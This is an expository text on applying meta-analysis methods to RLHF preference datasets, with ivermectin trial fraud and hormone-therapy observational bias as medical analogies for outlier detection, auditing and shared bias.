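In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house annotators and members of the public labeled the same 209 pairs and could mark a tie. The two groups gave the same label 70% of the time, nearly as often as the trained annotators agreed with each other. They gave opposite labels only 4.5% of the time, so most of their disagreements involved a tie.

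These figures suggest that changing the raters often matters little, but high overall agreement can hide strong disagreement about particular kinds of pairs. Movva and colleagues found that in 16% of LMArena pairs, one response refuses the request and the other doesn't. If experts disagreed with visitors on all of those pairs and agreed on 95% of the rest, overall agreement would still be about 80%. To explain a particular disagreement, researchers have to compare the groups on the feature they disagree about.

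MultiPref is the best public dataset for such a comparison. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of its 10,461 pairs. *Whose Gold?* (2026) uses it to compare the two groups and concludes that they disagree a lot about individual pairs, although a ranking of only a few models can hide this. The same analysis is impossible with PRISM, where only one person rated each conversation, and with HelpSteer2, which contains combined scores without rater identities.

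An AI second rater costs less than a human one. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* keeps the prompts and responses from a dataset of 155,000 human comparisons and replaces the human labels with Gemini 3 Flash's choices.

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) combined raters and prompts from three teams. Raters compared models on 150 prompts, some from their own team and some from the other two. The results depended on which team had supplied the prompts, but not in the same way for every team. Team 1 favoured the specially trained models more often on its own prompts, while Teams 2 and 3 favoured them more often on other teams' prompts.

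No published study appears to have swapped raters, prompts and responses between two established preference datasets, but studying each of these separately provides some evidence about why the datasets disagree.

### How the responses were sampled

The clearest evidence concerns the responses. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) kept PRISM's prompts and used one AI judge for all the labels, but obtained the responses in three ways. The first version used several independent samples from a single Llama model, the second kept PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third had the Llama model write four responses at once that "represent diverse values".

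They told the judge which values to prefer, such as traditional ones, and fine-tuned models on its choices. With either of the first two sets of responses, the fine-tuned models expressed those values barely more than the original models did, with win rates near 50%. With the deliberately diverse responses, win rates rose to about 70–90%. The judge had the same preferences throughout, but only one of the three datasets revealed them. Two datasets can therefore seem to disagree even if their raters want the same thing.

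The reason is that independent samples are too alike. On separate everyday prompts, only 15% of the sets of four independently sampled responses contained a traditional response, compared with 60% when the model wrote the four together.

PRISM's independent samples help explain why it mostly measured preferences about tone and engagement, while Community Alignment measured preferences about content, although both gave raters the same instruction. PRISM also told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, which leaves little room for headings and lists, so the dataset is a poor guide to how much people like long, structured answers.

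Adding a single option can also shift the results. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between a default response from Llama and three responses written to represent different values. Americans picked the default 61% of the time and Indians 35%. When the analysis included choices of the default, people seemed to favor individual autonomy (self-expression) over economic and physical security, but the average was close to balanced when those choices were excluded.

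The dislike of sustainability advice in Community Alignment probably has a similar origin. Movva and colleagues attribute the dislike mainly to the advice being off topic, and a model that has to produce diverse values for every prompt will bring up sustainability where nobody asked about it. For example, one person asked for elegant outfits for a formal event. The chosen response suggested a classic black tuxedo, and the rejected one opened with the claim that sustainability should be at the forefront of fashion choices. Another person wanted help building a first website and got advice about its environmental impact.

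The raters' own views seem to matter too, since the size of the effect varied with their politics and country. A direct test would use whether each comparison's prompt relates to the environment as a moderator. If the penalty disappears on relevant prompts, the raters disliked sustainability content only when it was irrelevant. This distinction also matters for training, because without it a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability in answers to people who asked about it.

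### Who the raters were

Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, kept the material fixed while the raters varied. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All groups drew on the same 1,761 prompts and responses. After adjusting for the other characteristics, the main differences were:

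| Raters | Compared with | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 18% less toxic, 20.9% less stereotypically biased |
| Conservatives | Liberals | 27.9% more sensitive, 27% more emotionally aware |
| Black participants | White participants | 58% more sensitive, 44% more emotionally aware |
| Ages 51 to 60 | Ages 18 to 30 | 40.6% less helpful |

The percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe changes in odds rather than points on the scale. They are also based on ratings of single responses, so a group that rates everything as more sensitive could still make the same choices between two responses as everyone else.

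Raters within each group also disagreed substantially. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group. A person's gender or politics therefore only weakly predicts how they will rate a response.

Ali and colleagues also trained models on the ratings, and those trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. The way they combined conflicting ratings made a larger difference, of 0.084. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, while keeping only the majority view reduced it by 0.158. Models trained on two datasets with identical raters could therefore differ because one publisher released all the ratings and the other released only the majority label.

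Demographic groups don't always differ in their preferences. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked 550 people to choose between two actions in everyday scenarios. All the demographic groups it recorded chose the action that showed a given trait at similar rates.

Country may be a weak moderator of preferences, even though international surveys find large differences in values between countries. Zhang and colleagues built their survey around two dimensions that explain much of this variation, but preferences were distributed very similarly across their five countries and varied widely within each. They suggest that everyday requests, such as travel tips or help with writing, are less political than the questions in international surveys. Adjusting datasets of such requests for national values would therefore probably correct for a difference that the prompts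 didn't bring out.

Kirk and colleagues found regional differences in PRISM's model rankings. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. But samples of 100 people gave very noisy rankings, so some of these shifts may be due to chance. The subject of the conversation also changed the rankings. Zephyr-7B did well on controversial topics but not in unguided conversations, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

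### Refusals on LMArena

The conflict over refusals is the best-documented disagreement that a developer could trace to particular comparisons and change. The 31-point penalty for refusals was the largest effect of any LMArena feature. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which this feature was strongest. Typically, a visitor had asked for sexual or otherwise harmful content, one model had refused, and the other had written it. The visitors almost always chose the model that complied.

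Avoiding sexual descriptions lowered the win rate by a further 14 points. The effect stayed the same when the researchers removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal, so it does not simply reflect visitors' dislike of refusals.

Kirk and colleagues found that refusals also lowered ratings in PRISM, where models often declined to discuss controversial topics. LMArena's voters stand out because they punished even refusals of harmful requests, which HH-RLHF's raters tended to reward.

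These are the pairs that Movva and colleagues relabelled in the experiment described earlier. They ranked the pairs by the strength of the refusal feature and reversed the label on up to 1,000 of the strongest, so that the refusal became the preferred response. As they reversed more labels, the reward model's safety accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. The original 8.9% was so far below chance that the model must have learned to prefer unsafe answers. Scores on the rest of the benchmark, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

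These few changes had such a large effect because they all concerned the same feature. The 1,000 reversals also changed LMArena's ranking of language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points on the site's Elo scale, and the scores of 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

But reversing a label records the opposite of what the voter chose, replacing the voter's judgment with the developer's. Deleting the pairs would have been milder, since it would have removed the voters' judgments without replacing them. The benchmark can't show who was right, because its safety questions reflect its designers' view of when a model should refuse.

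A developer may have good reasons to overrule people who reward harmful content, but it should describe the change as a safety policy, not as noise removal, and report the effect of refusals before and after the change. Otherwise, tau will fall and LMArena and HH-RLHF will seem to agree about refusals, even though no voter has changed their mind.

### Checking indirect comparisons against direct ones

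Medical researchers often want to compare two drugs that few trials have tested against each other. If some trials compare drug X with drug Y, and others compare Y with Z, network meta-analysis combines them into an indirect comparison of X with Z. On the log-odds scale, the calculation is an addition:

indirect effect of X over Z = effect of X over Y + effect of Y over Z

If other trials compare X with Z directly, the researchers can subtract the direct result from the indirect one. A difference too large to be due to chance is called inconsistency, and it suggests that the trials differ in something that changes the effects, such as how ill the patients were.

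The same check works for language models. Suppose one preference dataset gives model X an advantage of 0.40 over Y, and another gives Y an advantage of 0.30 over Z, each with a standard error of 0.05. The indirect estimate for X over Z is 0.70. In a third dataset, which compares X with Z directly, the advantage is 0.35, with a standard error of 0.06. The two estimates differ by 0.35, with a standard error of 0.09, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all three datasets would hide this disagreement, because the fitted advantage of X over Z must equal the sum of the other two. The fitted scores would be a compromise that matches none of the three results.

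Inconsistency can be checked only if the same items recur across datasets and the comparisons form a closed loop. Individual responses rarely recur, so the items usually have to be language models or broad types of response. PRISM and Chatbot Arena both record which model wrote each response, and Kirk and colleagues found that GPT models ranked much lower in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena. Inconsistency between the two datasets would therefore be unsurprising, but finding it would not show whether the prompts, responses or raters were the cause.

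A loop within one person's ratings of one set of responses is no evidence of consistency, because the differences between the ratings always add up. PRISM's participants, for example, rated each response on a scale from 1 to 100. If someone gives three responses 80, 60 and 30, the differences of 20 and 30 must sum to the 50 between the first and the last. The direct and indirect estimates have to come from separate judgments.

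## Outlying and corrupt datasets: the ivermectin trials

Preference datasets can disagree because their prompts, responses or raters differ, or because something went wrong when people collected or processed one of them. Medical statisticians have methods for spotting and discounting unusual studies. In the case of ivermectin, a drug that many doctors hoped would treat COVID-19, the decisive evidence came instead from the patient records of one trial.

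### Diagnostics for a dataset that stands apart

Leaving out one dataset at a time, as in the earlier comparison of weights, also gives the studentised residual, which measures how far the omitted dataset is from the rest:

residual = (its estimate − mean of the others) / √(its standard error² + tau² of the others + standard error² of their mean)

Omitting the dataset matters because an extreme estimate would otherwise pull the mean towards itself and inflate tau, making the estimate look less extreme. altmeta's *metaoutliers* function labels a study an outlier if its residual is above 3 or below −3.

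An outlier need not affect the result much, so analysts also measure influence. DFBETAS is the number of standard errors by which the mean changes when the analyst leaves a dataset out. The documentation in metafor's *Model Diagnostics for 'rma.uni' Objects* treats a value beyond 1 in either direction as influential. For the five datasets on informal tone, with REML estimates of tau, the diagnostics are:

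| Dataset left out | Its effect | Mean of the other four | Tau of the other four | Studentised residual | DFBETAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30 | −0.12 | 0.25 | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| B | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.33 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| C | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.31 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| D | −0.40 | +0.05 | 0.24 | −1.7 | −0.8 |
| E | +0.20 | −0.10 | 0.29 | +0.9 | +0.5 |

Removing D moves the mean from −0.04 to +0.05, but this is less than one standard error, and D's residual is well short of −3. Cook's distance, a related measure, has a cut-off of 50% in metafor. D reaches 50.6% and A 49.4%, a difference too small to justify suspecting D and trusting A, and metafor's documentation describes its cut-offs as somewhat arbitrary. D and A are at opposite ends of a wide range, and these numbers are not evidence that either is faulty.

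Five datasets are also too few for these tools. In *Do decisions about outliers and influential effects matter?*, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2026) required at least ten estimates, because influence diagnostics are unreliable with fewer. They applied four common methods of handling outliers to 358 meta-analyses in behavioural science. The median change in the pooled effect was small, at most 0.047 standard deviations. But in 11.5% of the meta-analyses, at least one of the four methods changed whether the result was statistically significant. Nearly all of these results were already close to the significance threshold, as the average for informality is.

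The diagnostics work best when only one dataset is bad. Suppose five datasets have effects of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.30, each with a standard error of 0.02, and a processing script swaps the winner and the loser in the last one. Its effect becomes −0.30 and its studentised residual is −12, which marks it as a clear outlier. If the script also swaps the labels in the fourth dataset, the two residuals are only −1.2 and −1.5. This is called masking, and it happens because each corrupt dataset makes the datasets it is grouped with look so varied that the other corrupt one no longer seems unusual.

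### Models that discount distant estimates

A robust model gives a distant dataset less weight without removing it. The usual random-effects model assumes that the true effects follow a normal distribution, in which very distant values are almost impossible. A distant value therefore pulls the estimated mean towards it and increases tau. Student's t distribution has heavier tails, so it can accommodate a distant value with less change to the mean. Its degrees of freedom, ν, control how heavy the tails are, and when ν is large the distribution is nearly normal.

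The version in Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A novel robust meta-analysis model using the t distribution for outlier accommodation*, multiplies each dataset's usual weight by a factor that depends on its distance from the mean:

weight = 1 / (standard error² + tau²) × (ν + 1) / (ν + d²)

d² = (estimate − mean)² / (standard error² + tau²)

The algorithm calculates the weights, uses them to update the mean, tau and ν, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. An earlier model used the t distribution only for the true effects and kept the sampling errors normal, which makes the calculation harder. For datasets with thousands of comparisons, the two models should give similar estimates because the sampling errors are small.

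A mixture model instead assumes that most datasets come from a narrow distribution of effects and a few come from a much wider one with the same centre. The model estimates the probability that each dataset belongs to the wide distribution, and gives the dataset less weight the higher that probability is. Analysts commonly call a dataset an outlier if the probability is above 0.9.

This table shows how the weights change as a dataset moves away from the mean, relative to its weight in the usual model. The mixture in this example expects 10% of datasets to be outliers, with a spread five times as wide as the rest:

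| Distance from the mean (d) | Normal model | t model, ν = 4 | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

A dataset's pull on the mean is its weight times its distance from the mean. In the normal model, this pull keeps growing with distance. In the t model, it peaks at a distance of 2 and then declines, so a very extreme estimate distorts the mean less than a moderately unusual one. The mixture model barely reduces the weight of ordinary datasets but cuts weights sharply between distances of 2 and 5. Its results can depend on the algorithm's starting values, so analysts run it several times. In tests on four real collections of studies, Wang and colleagues found that their t model still gave sensible results with extreme outliers, where the mixture model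 and the earlier t model could fail.

The median is simpler still, because it depends only on the order of the estimates. If D's effect were −40 instead of −0.40, the median of the five would still be −0.10. But the analyst has to decide how to weight the datasets. If each dataset counts in proportion to its precision, the median is +0.20, because B, C and D together have slightly less than half the weight.

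In the example, the five estimates are spread fairly evenly, so the t model's best-fitting ν is very large and the mean stays at −0.04. Even if the team sets ν to 4, D's share of the weight falls only from 19% to 16%, and the mean is still −0.04.

The datasets with swapped labels show what each method can withstand. The correct average is 0.26:

| Datasets with swapped labels | Random-effects mean | t model | Median |
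|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.25 |
| One | +0.14 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Two | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.20 |
| Three | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.25 |

The t model almost completely removes the effect of one corrupt dataset. When two of the five datasets are corrupt, a normal distribution with a large tau fits the estimates better than a heavy-tailed one, so the t model gives the ordinary mean. The median still works with two corrupt datasets but has the wrong sign with three. No method can do better from the estimates alone, because three reversed datasets out of five look just like two reversed datasets out of five would if raters disliked the feature.

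Wang and colleagues give a general limit of 1/(ν + 1) on the share of arbitrarily bad studies that their model can tolerate, which is one in five when ν is 4. They don't let ν go below 1, where the limit is one half.

### How ivermectin seemed to save lives

Ivermectin is a cheap antiparasitic drug that acted against the COVID-19 virus in laboratory tests. Around the start of 2021, Andrew Hill presented a meta-analysis in which the drug reduced deaths by 83%. Paul Sax edited the journal that later published the work. His *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (NEJM, 2022) reports that Hill had contacted the researchers who ran the largest trial, and that they repeatedly assured him their data were sound.

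The published version, *Meta-analysis of Randomized Trials of Ivermectin to Treat SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (2021), appeared in July and included more trials. In 11 trials of moderate or severe illness, 35 of the 1,064 patients given ivermectin died, compared with 93 of the 1,063 not given it, a 56% reduction in the risk of death.

One of the trials was an Egyptian study by Elgazzar and colleagues, available only as a preprint. Some epidemiologists and reporters obtained its raw data. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Ivermectin*, some patients appeared to have died before the trial started, and other patients' records came in groups of four that looked copied and pasted. The preprint's host withdrew it in mid-July. In August, Retraction Watch (2021) reported that Hill's team would retract the meta-analysis and submit a new version without the trial.

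The new version, *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022), grouped the trials by their risk of bias and by checks on the raw data where these were available. In the table, a risk ratio below 1 means fewer deaths with ivermectin:

| Analysis | Risk ratio for death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hill's first presentation | 0.17 | 0.08 to 0.35 |
| Published meta-analysis, 2021 | 0.44 | 0.25 to 0.77 |
| The potentially fraudulent trial alone | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.35 |
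| Trials at low risk of bias, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.56 to 1.66 |
| Later meta-analysis, without trials at high risk of bias | 0.93 | 0.74 to 1.18 |

The last row comes from *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, which covers 40 trials and found no significant effect on deaths, with or without the weaker trials. Its interval still includes a reduction of about a quarter, but the large early benefit no longer appears. COVID-OUT and ACTIV-6, two large placebo-controlled trials in outpatients, were still running when Sax wrote, and both later found no meaningful benefit.

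Removing bad trials can leave little to pool. *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19* (Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2022) found only four trials, and rated one as potentially fraudulent, two as having a high risk of bias, and the last as raising some concerns.

Outlier statistics would probably not have exposed the Egyptian trial. Based on the published intervals, its result was roughly 2 to 2.5 standard errors from the average of the other trials in the 2021 meta-analysis, within the usual cut-off of 3. A t model with ν = 4 would have cut its weight by about half. The result did not look impossible because the trial's interval was wide and other weak trials also favoured the drug.

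In another 2021 meta-analysis, of 15 trials, the statistical outlier was a Brazilian trial by Fonseca rather than the problematic trial by Elgazzar. Leaving out Fonseca's trial cut I² from 49% to 22% and lowered the risk ratio from 0.38 to 0.31, which made ivermectin look even more effective. The reviewers kept it in their main analysis because they judged its risk of bias to be low. They also judged the randomisation in Elgazzar's trial satisfactory, so a standard quality checklist did not catch the problem either.

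In response to the ivermectin trials, a group including Jack Lawrence and Kyle Sheldrick proposed that meta-analysts exclude every trial that doesn't share its individual patient data (Medical Xpress, 2021). They argue that early planning and anonymisation can protect privacy. Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz, who also investigated the trials, told ScienceAlert that only line-by-line data can reveal this kind of fraud. The title of a response in the journal that published the proposal states the opposing view: *Meta-analyses based on summary data can provide timely, thorough and reliable evidence* (2022). The proposed rule would also exclude many sound older trials whose records nobody can share any more. But the ivermectin case supports the call for individual patient data, since the published summaries did not contain the evidence of fraud.

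### Auditing preference data

The equivalent of a patient record is the log behind each label, with the rater's identifier, the time, the order of the responses and their full text. Measuring a reward model's accuracy is a poor substitute for checking these logs, since accuracy did not fall much in the flipped-label experiments by Shen and colleagues described earlier. Calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right, did not reveal the flipped labels either. In one of their tests on UltraFeedback, the calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when they flipped 30% of the labels, because the model became less confident.

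Duplicated rows are the easiest fault to look for. If every comparison appears four times, the effect stays the same but the dataset gets four times the weight in a precision-weighted average. Repeated rows can be legitimate, though. Havranek and colleagues found 664 rows that repeated an earlier effect and standard error in the same meta-analysis. They could check the original sources for the exercise studies, and found that the matching rows were separate groups of people whose results happened to agree after rounding. In preference data, a repeated prompt alone is weak evidence of copying, because many people will ask for a joke about cats. But a row that repeats the prompt, two long responses, rater and timestamp is almost certainly a copy. Auditors should also look for comparisons that appear in more than one dataset.

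Response times can show that a rater didn't read the text. At 250 words per minute, reading two 200-word responses takes about a minute and a half. A rater who usually takes five seconds is at best skimming them. A single fast choice is weak evidence of this, because a rater can recognize a refusal at a glance.

Agreement between raters can be suspiciously high as well as low. If honest raters agree 73% of the time, two of them should agree on 146 of 200 pairs they both rated, give or take 6. Agreement on 190 suggests that one person is using both accounts, one rater is copying the other, or both are pasting the question into the same language model.

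On public websites, automated votes may arrive in bursts, at regular intervals or from a few network addresses, or they may always favour one model. These patterns matter most when a bot operator wants to change a ranking, as in an experiment discussed later.

Some raters choose without regard to the text. If the website shuffles the responses, an honest rater should pick the left one about half the time. A rater who picks it in 130 of 200 pairs is more than four standard deviations above the expected 100. An auditor can look for subtler habits by trying to predict the labels from everything except the text, such as the side of the screen and the time of day. If the predictions are clearly better than chance, the labels partly reflect something other than the responses.

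Another test is to include some pairs with an undisputed answer, for instance by replacing one response with an answer to a different question. A rater who clicks at random has a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 right. If a dataset's labels are wrong on nearly all of these pairs, someone has probably swapped the winner and the loser, and the team can reverse the labels instead of discarding them.

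The team should write these checks into its protocol and apply them to every dataset. If it audits only the datasets with inconvenient results, it will find faults only in those, and a corrupt dataset that agrees with the others will stay in the analysis. Faults that all the datasets share don't produce an outlier.

Many public datasets lack the necessary logs, including HH-RLHF, one of the most widely used preference datasets. A rule as strict as the one for ivermectin trials would exclude them. A milder rule would be to keep such datasets but report the pooled results with and without them.

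### When the outlier is a sincere minority

The main objection to discounting outliers is that a minority's sincere preferences look just like errors. Suppose 19 datasets come from raters in one country who like informality, and the twentieth comes from a country where people find it rude. If the twentieth dataset's estimate is five standard deviations from the mean, the t model in the earlier table cuts its weight to 17% of the usual value, and the mixture model cuts it to 4%. Yet its labels may be accurate, and it may be the only evidence about a group that the company serves.

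For this reason, a team should down-weight a dataset only if there is evidence of error besides the disagreement itself. A good test is whether the evidence would still count against the dataset if its results matched the others. Copied rows and five-second judgments pass this test, but an unusual dislike of informality does not. A large residual is still a good reason to look at a dataset first. metafor's *Plot of Influence Diagnostics* advises analysts to find out why a study is unusual instead of just removing it, because the reason may be a moderator.

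Some audit checks meant to detect bad data actually measure disagreement. For example, a platform that removes raters for agreeing too rarely with the majority will remove honest people with unusual tastes. It is fairer to check whether raters give the same answer when they see the same pair again. If an audit also tests raters on pairs with an undisputed answer, every group has to agree on that answer. Misspelled gibberish is a safe choice for the worse response in such a pair, but a rude joke isn't, because some groups may prefer it.

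Methods that correct individual labels have a similar weakness. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe three from 2024 in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*. R3M treats corrupt comparisons as rare outliers when it fits the reward model. rDPO assumes that labels flip at random and adjusts the training objective to remove the resulting bias. ROPO filters out or down-weights comparisons it flags as probably wrong. These methods are reasonable for scattered mistakes, but their assumptions don't fit a dataset whose raters consistently want something different.

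Shi and colleagues extend this work to several sources that label the same comparisons. They assume that the differences between each source's probability of choosing a response and an ideal rater's add up to at most ω. They prove that, with M sources and K rounds of training, their algorithm's total loss of reward grows roughly as √(K/M) + ω, and that no algorithm can achieve a better rate in the worst case. With 10,000 rounds and an ω of 100, going from 4 sources to 16 lowers the first term from 50 to 25 but leaves the second at 100. Pooling the labels as if they were all correct can lead to a far larger loss, which grows as ω√K until it reaches the order of K.

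The result assumes one ideal rater. Shi and colleagues contrast their approach with work that treats different preferences as several valid objectives. Their model counts every departure from the ideal as imperfection, even when a rater sincerely wants something else.

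## Errors that pooling does not remove: hormone therapy and unpublished trials

An error in only one dataset tends to stand out because it makes that dataset disagree with the others. The methods described so far do not detect an error that every dataset shares, because it does not make them disagree.

### Five datasets with the same error

Suppose a confident tone raises the log-odds of winning by 0.10 among the people a team wants to serve, but a flaw shared by all five of its datasets adds 0.15. The five estimates are 0.23, 0.24, 0.25, 0.26 and 0.27, each with a standard error of 0.02. The pooled estimate is 0.25, with a standard error of 0.02/√5, or 0.009, and a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.27. The true effect of 0.10 is about 17 standard errors below the pooled estimate.

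The usual diagnostics all look good. Q is 2.5, less than its 4 degrees of freedom, so I² and tau are both zero and the random-effects average equals the common-effect average. No dataset is an outlier, and leaving out any one of them hardly changes the result.

The expected squared error of an average of k equally precise estimates has two parts:

expected squared error = (shared bias)² + (standard error)² / k

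Adding datasets shrinks only the second part. The typical error is 0.151 with one dataset, 0.150 with five, and still 0.150 with a hundred.

Biases that vary between datasets do less harm, because they partly cancel and the variation shows up in tau. But their average remains in the pooled estimate, and comparing the datasets cannot reveal it. To detect it, the team needs a relatively small amount of evidence without the flaw. A clean sample of 1,600 pairs that differ in tone has a standard error of 0.05, which is a third of the typical error of the pooled estimate from about 50,000 pairs.

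### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Hormone replacement therapy relieves hot flushes and other symptoms of menopause. In the 1980s and 1990s, many doctors came to believe that it also protected women from heart disease. Their evidence came from observational studies, in which women and their doctors chose the treatment, rather than from trials that assigned it at random. *Estrogen Found to Reduce Risk of Heart Disease* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reported a 45% reduction in risk from the largest study of its kind.

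Other studies seemed to confirm this. The review *Estrogen replacement therapy and coronary heart disease* (1991) covered six studies that compared women with heart disease to women from the general population. Estrogen users had a lower risk in all six, although only one result was statistically significant by itself. Five studies of hospital patients mostly found no effect, but according to the review, they were hard to interpret because of problems in choosing the comparison patients.

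US prescriptions for hormone therapy rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992. Suissa (2012), in *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, gives these figures along with the results of a 1998 meta-analysis and of the Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a large trial that reported in 2002. A relative risk below 1 means less heart disease with hormones:

| Evidence | Treatment | Relative risk of coronary heart disease | 95% interval |
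|---|---|---|---|
| Observational studies, pooled in 1998 | Estrogen alone | 0.70 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Observational studies, pooled in 1998 | Estrogen and progestin | 0.66 | 0.53 to 0.84 |
| WHI trial, 2002 | Estrogen and progestin | 1.29 | 1.02 to 1.63 |

The two results for combined therapy differ by a factor of almost two, or about four standard errors on the log scale, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The WHI was also not the only trial to find no benefit. Humphries and Gill (2003), in *Risks and benefits of hormone replacement therapy*, report a relative risk of 0.99 (0.84 to 1.17) in a trial of women who already had heart disease. The results for estrogen alone conflict less. According to *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, the WHI's separate trial of estrogen did not find a significant increase in heart disease.

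### Why the observational studies agreed

Women who took hormones were often already healthier and better off. Humphrey, Takano and Chan, in *Postmenopausal hormone replacement therapy and cardiovascular disease*, found that current users had a relative risk of cardiovascular death of 0.64 (0.44 to 0.93). A review of studies up to December 2000 stated its main result in its title, *Observational studies adjusting for socioeconomic status and lifestyle show no association*. The observational literature therefore showed signs of this bias before the WHI reported.

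Many studies also compared women who were already taking hormones with women who were not. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, call this prevalent user bias. If hormones cause heart attacks in some women soon after they start taking them, those women are no longer among the current users when the study begins. The remaining users tolerated the treatment, so it looks safer than it is.

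Two reanalyses suggest that this mattered a great deal. In one, *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the observational studies that had suggested protection. They compared women who had just started hormones with women who had not, as a trial would. The hazard ratio, a relative risk that accounts for when events happen, was 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) for the first two years and 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) for the whole period. The same study no longer showed the apparent protection.

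The WHI ran an observational study of 53,054 women alongside its trial. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* (Prentice, Langer and colleagues, 2005) found that, after adjusting for age, hazard ratios for heart disease, stroke and blood clots were 39% to 48% lower in the observational study than in the trial. After further adjustment for other differences between the women and for how long each had taken hormones, the results were similar, though some difference remained for stroke.

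Suissa emphasises a different error, called immortal time bias. One study of women who had heart bypass surgery reported 62% lower mortality among hormone users. Of the 92 users, 50 started hormones after the operation, but the researchers counted them as users from the day of surgery. A woman who had surgery in 1972 and started hormones in 1982 therefore added ten years to the user group during which she could not have died, since she had to be alive to start hormones.

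Suissa shows the size of this effect with rounded figures from a study of inhaled steroids for lung disease. Users and non-users each had 9,000 person-years of follow-up, with 1,000 deaths among users and 1,400 among non-users, a death rate ratio of 0.71. But 1,500 of the users' person-years came before their first prescription. Moving those years to the non-users gives 1,000 deaths in 7,500 person-years for users and 1,400 in 10,500 for non-users. Both rates are 13.3 deaths per 100 person-years, so the benefit disappears.

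Suissa found immortal time bias in four studies of hormone therapy. Pooling them would have made the estimate more precise without removing the bias. This bias probably does not explain the WHI's own observational results, because that study recorded who was taking hormones at the start.

Age may also have mattered. Women in the WHI trial often started hormones long after menopause, while women outside trials usually start near it. *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* gives the trial's relative risks for combined therapy as 0.89 for women less than 10 years past menopause, 1.22 for those 10 to 19 years past it, and 1.71 for those 20 or more years past it. Hernán and colleagues found a similar but less certain pattern, with 0.84 for women within 10 years of menopause and 1.12 for the rest. If this pattern is real, time since menopause is a moderator, and part of the original disagreement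 was a true difference between groups of women. It probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because even 0.89 is well above 0.66.

These explanations are compatible, and the reanalyses suggest that most of the gap came from the researchers' choice of comparison. Better comparisons brought observational data close to the trial's results. More studies of the old kind would have narrowed the interval around 0.7. Such flaws are common. Hansford and colleagues cite a survey of 200 observational drug studies in which over 75% had at least one avoidable bias from misaligned starting times.

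### Length, confidence and a single AI judge

A strong language model plays much the same role in preference data as the healthier women did in the hormone studies. Stronger models tend to give more accurate answers, which may also be longer and better formatted. If every dataset pairs strong models with weak ones, raters who care only about accuracy will appear to like formatting in all of them. A team can test for this by adding headings and lists to a copy of an answer and asking raters to choose between the copy and the original.

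Raters can also share habits. Lambert lists several known ones, including favoring long answers, certain formatting and flattery, and judging a response by its beginning. In the comparison by Movva and colleagues, direct answers and structured formatting won consistently. This is good evidence that raters choose such answers, but weak evidence that the answers are more useful.

The evidence that raters across datasets prefer confident answers is more mixed. In HH-RLHF, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a win rate 14 points lower. On Reddit, definitive, unqualified answers had a win rate 8 points higher. But in PRISM, where raters often discussed contentious subjects, definitive opinions had a win rate 8 points lower. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on HH-RLHF may learn to avoid all uncertainty, even though the raters may only have wanted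 an answer where one was possible.

Whether a preference for confident answers is a bias depends on what a company wants to predict. The preference is part of what it should measure if it wants to predict which answer people will pick at a glance. But if it wants to know which answer they would pick after checking the facts, the preference is an error that more quick votes can't correct. The company could give some raters the facts and see whether confidence affects their choices less.

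Datasets labeled by the same AI judge can share a bias even if they have nothing else in common. Suppose GPT-4 labels three datasets and chooses long answers more often than people do. The three estimates will agree closely because all of them measure GPT-4's preferences. A second judge from another company helps only if it doesn't have the same bias, which is uncertain when developers train their models on similar text. Comparing the judge's choices with people's on a sample of pairs is a better check.

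A judge that only identifies features can cause a similar problem. If the model that identified features for Movva and colleagues had labeled text as informal just because it contained exclamation marks, the informality estimates for all the datasets would have measured the effect of exclamation marks instead.

### Datasets that overlap

Datasets can also share random errors. If two datasets use the same 1,000 prompts, and by chance those prompts suit an informal tone unusually well, both estimates will be too high. Their errors are then correlated. For k equally precise estimates whose errors all have correlation ρ with one another, the average is only as precise as an average of this many independent ones:

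effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

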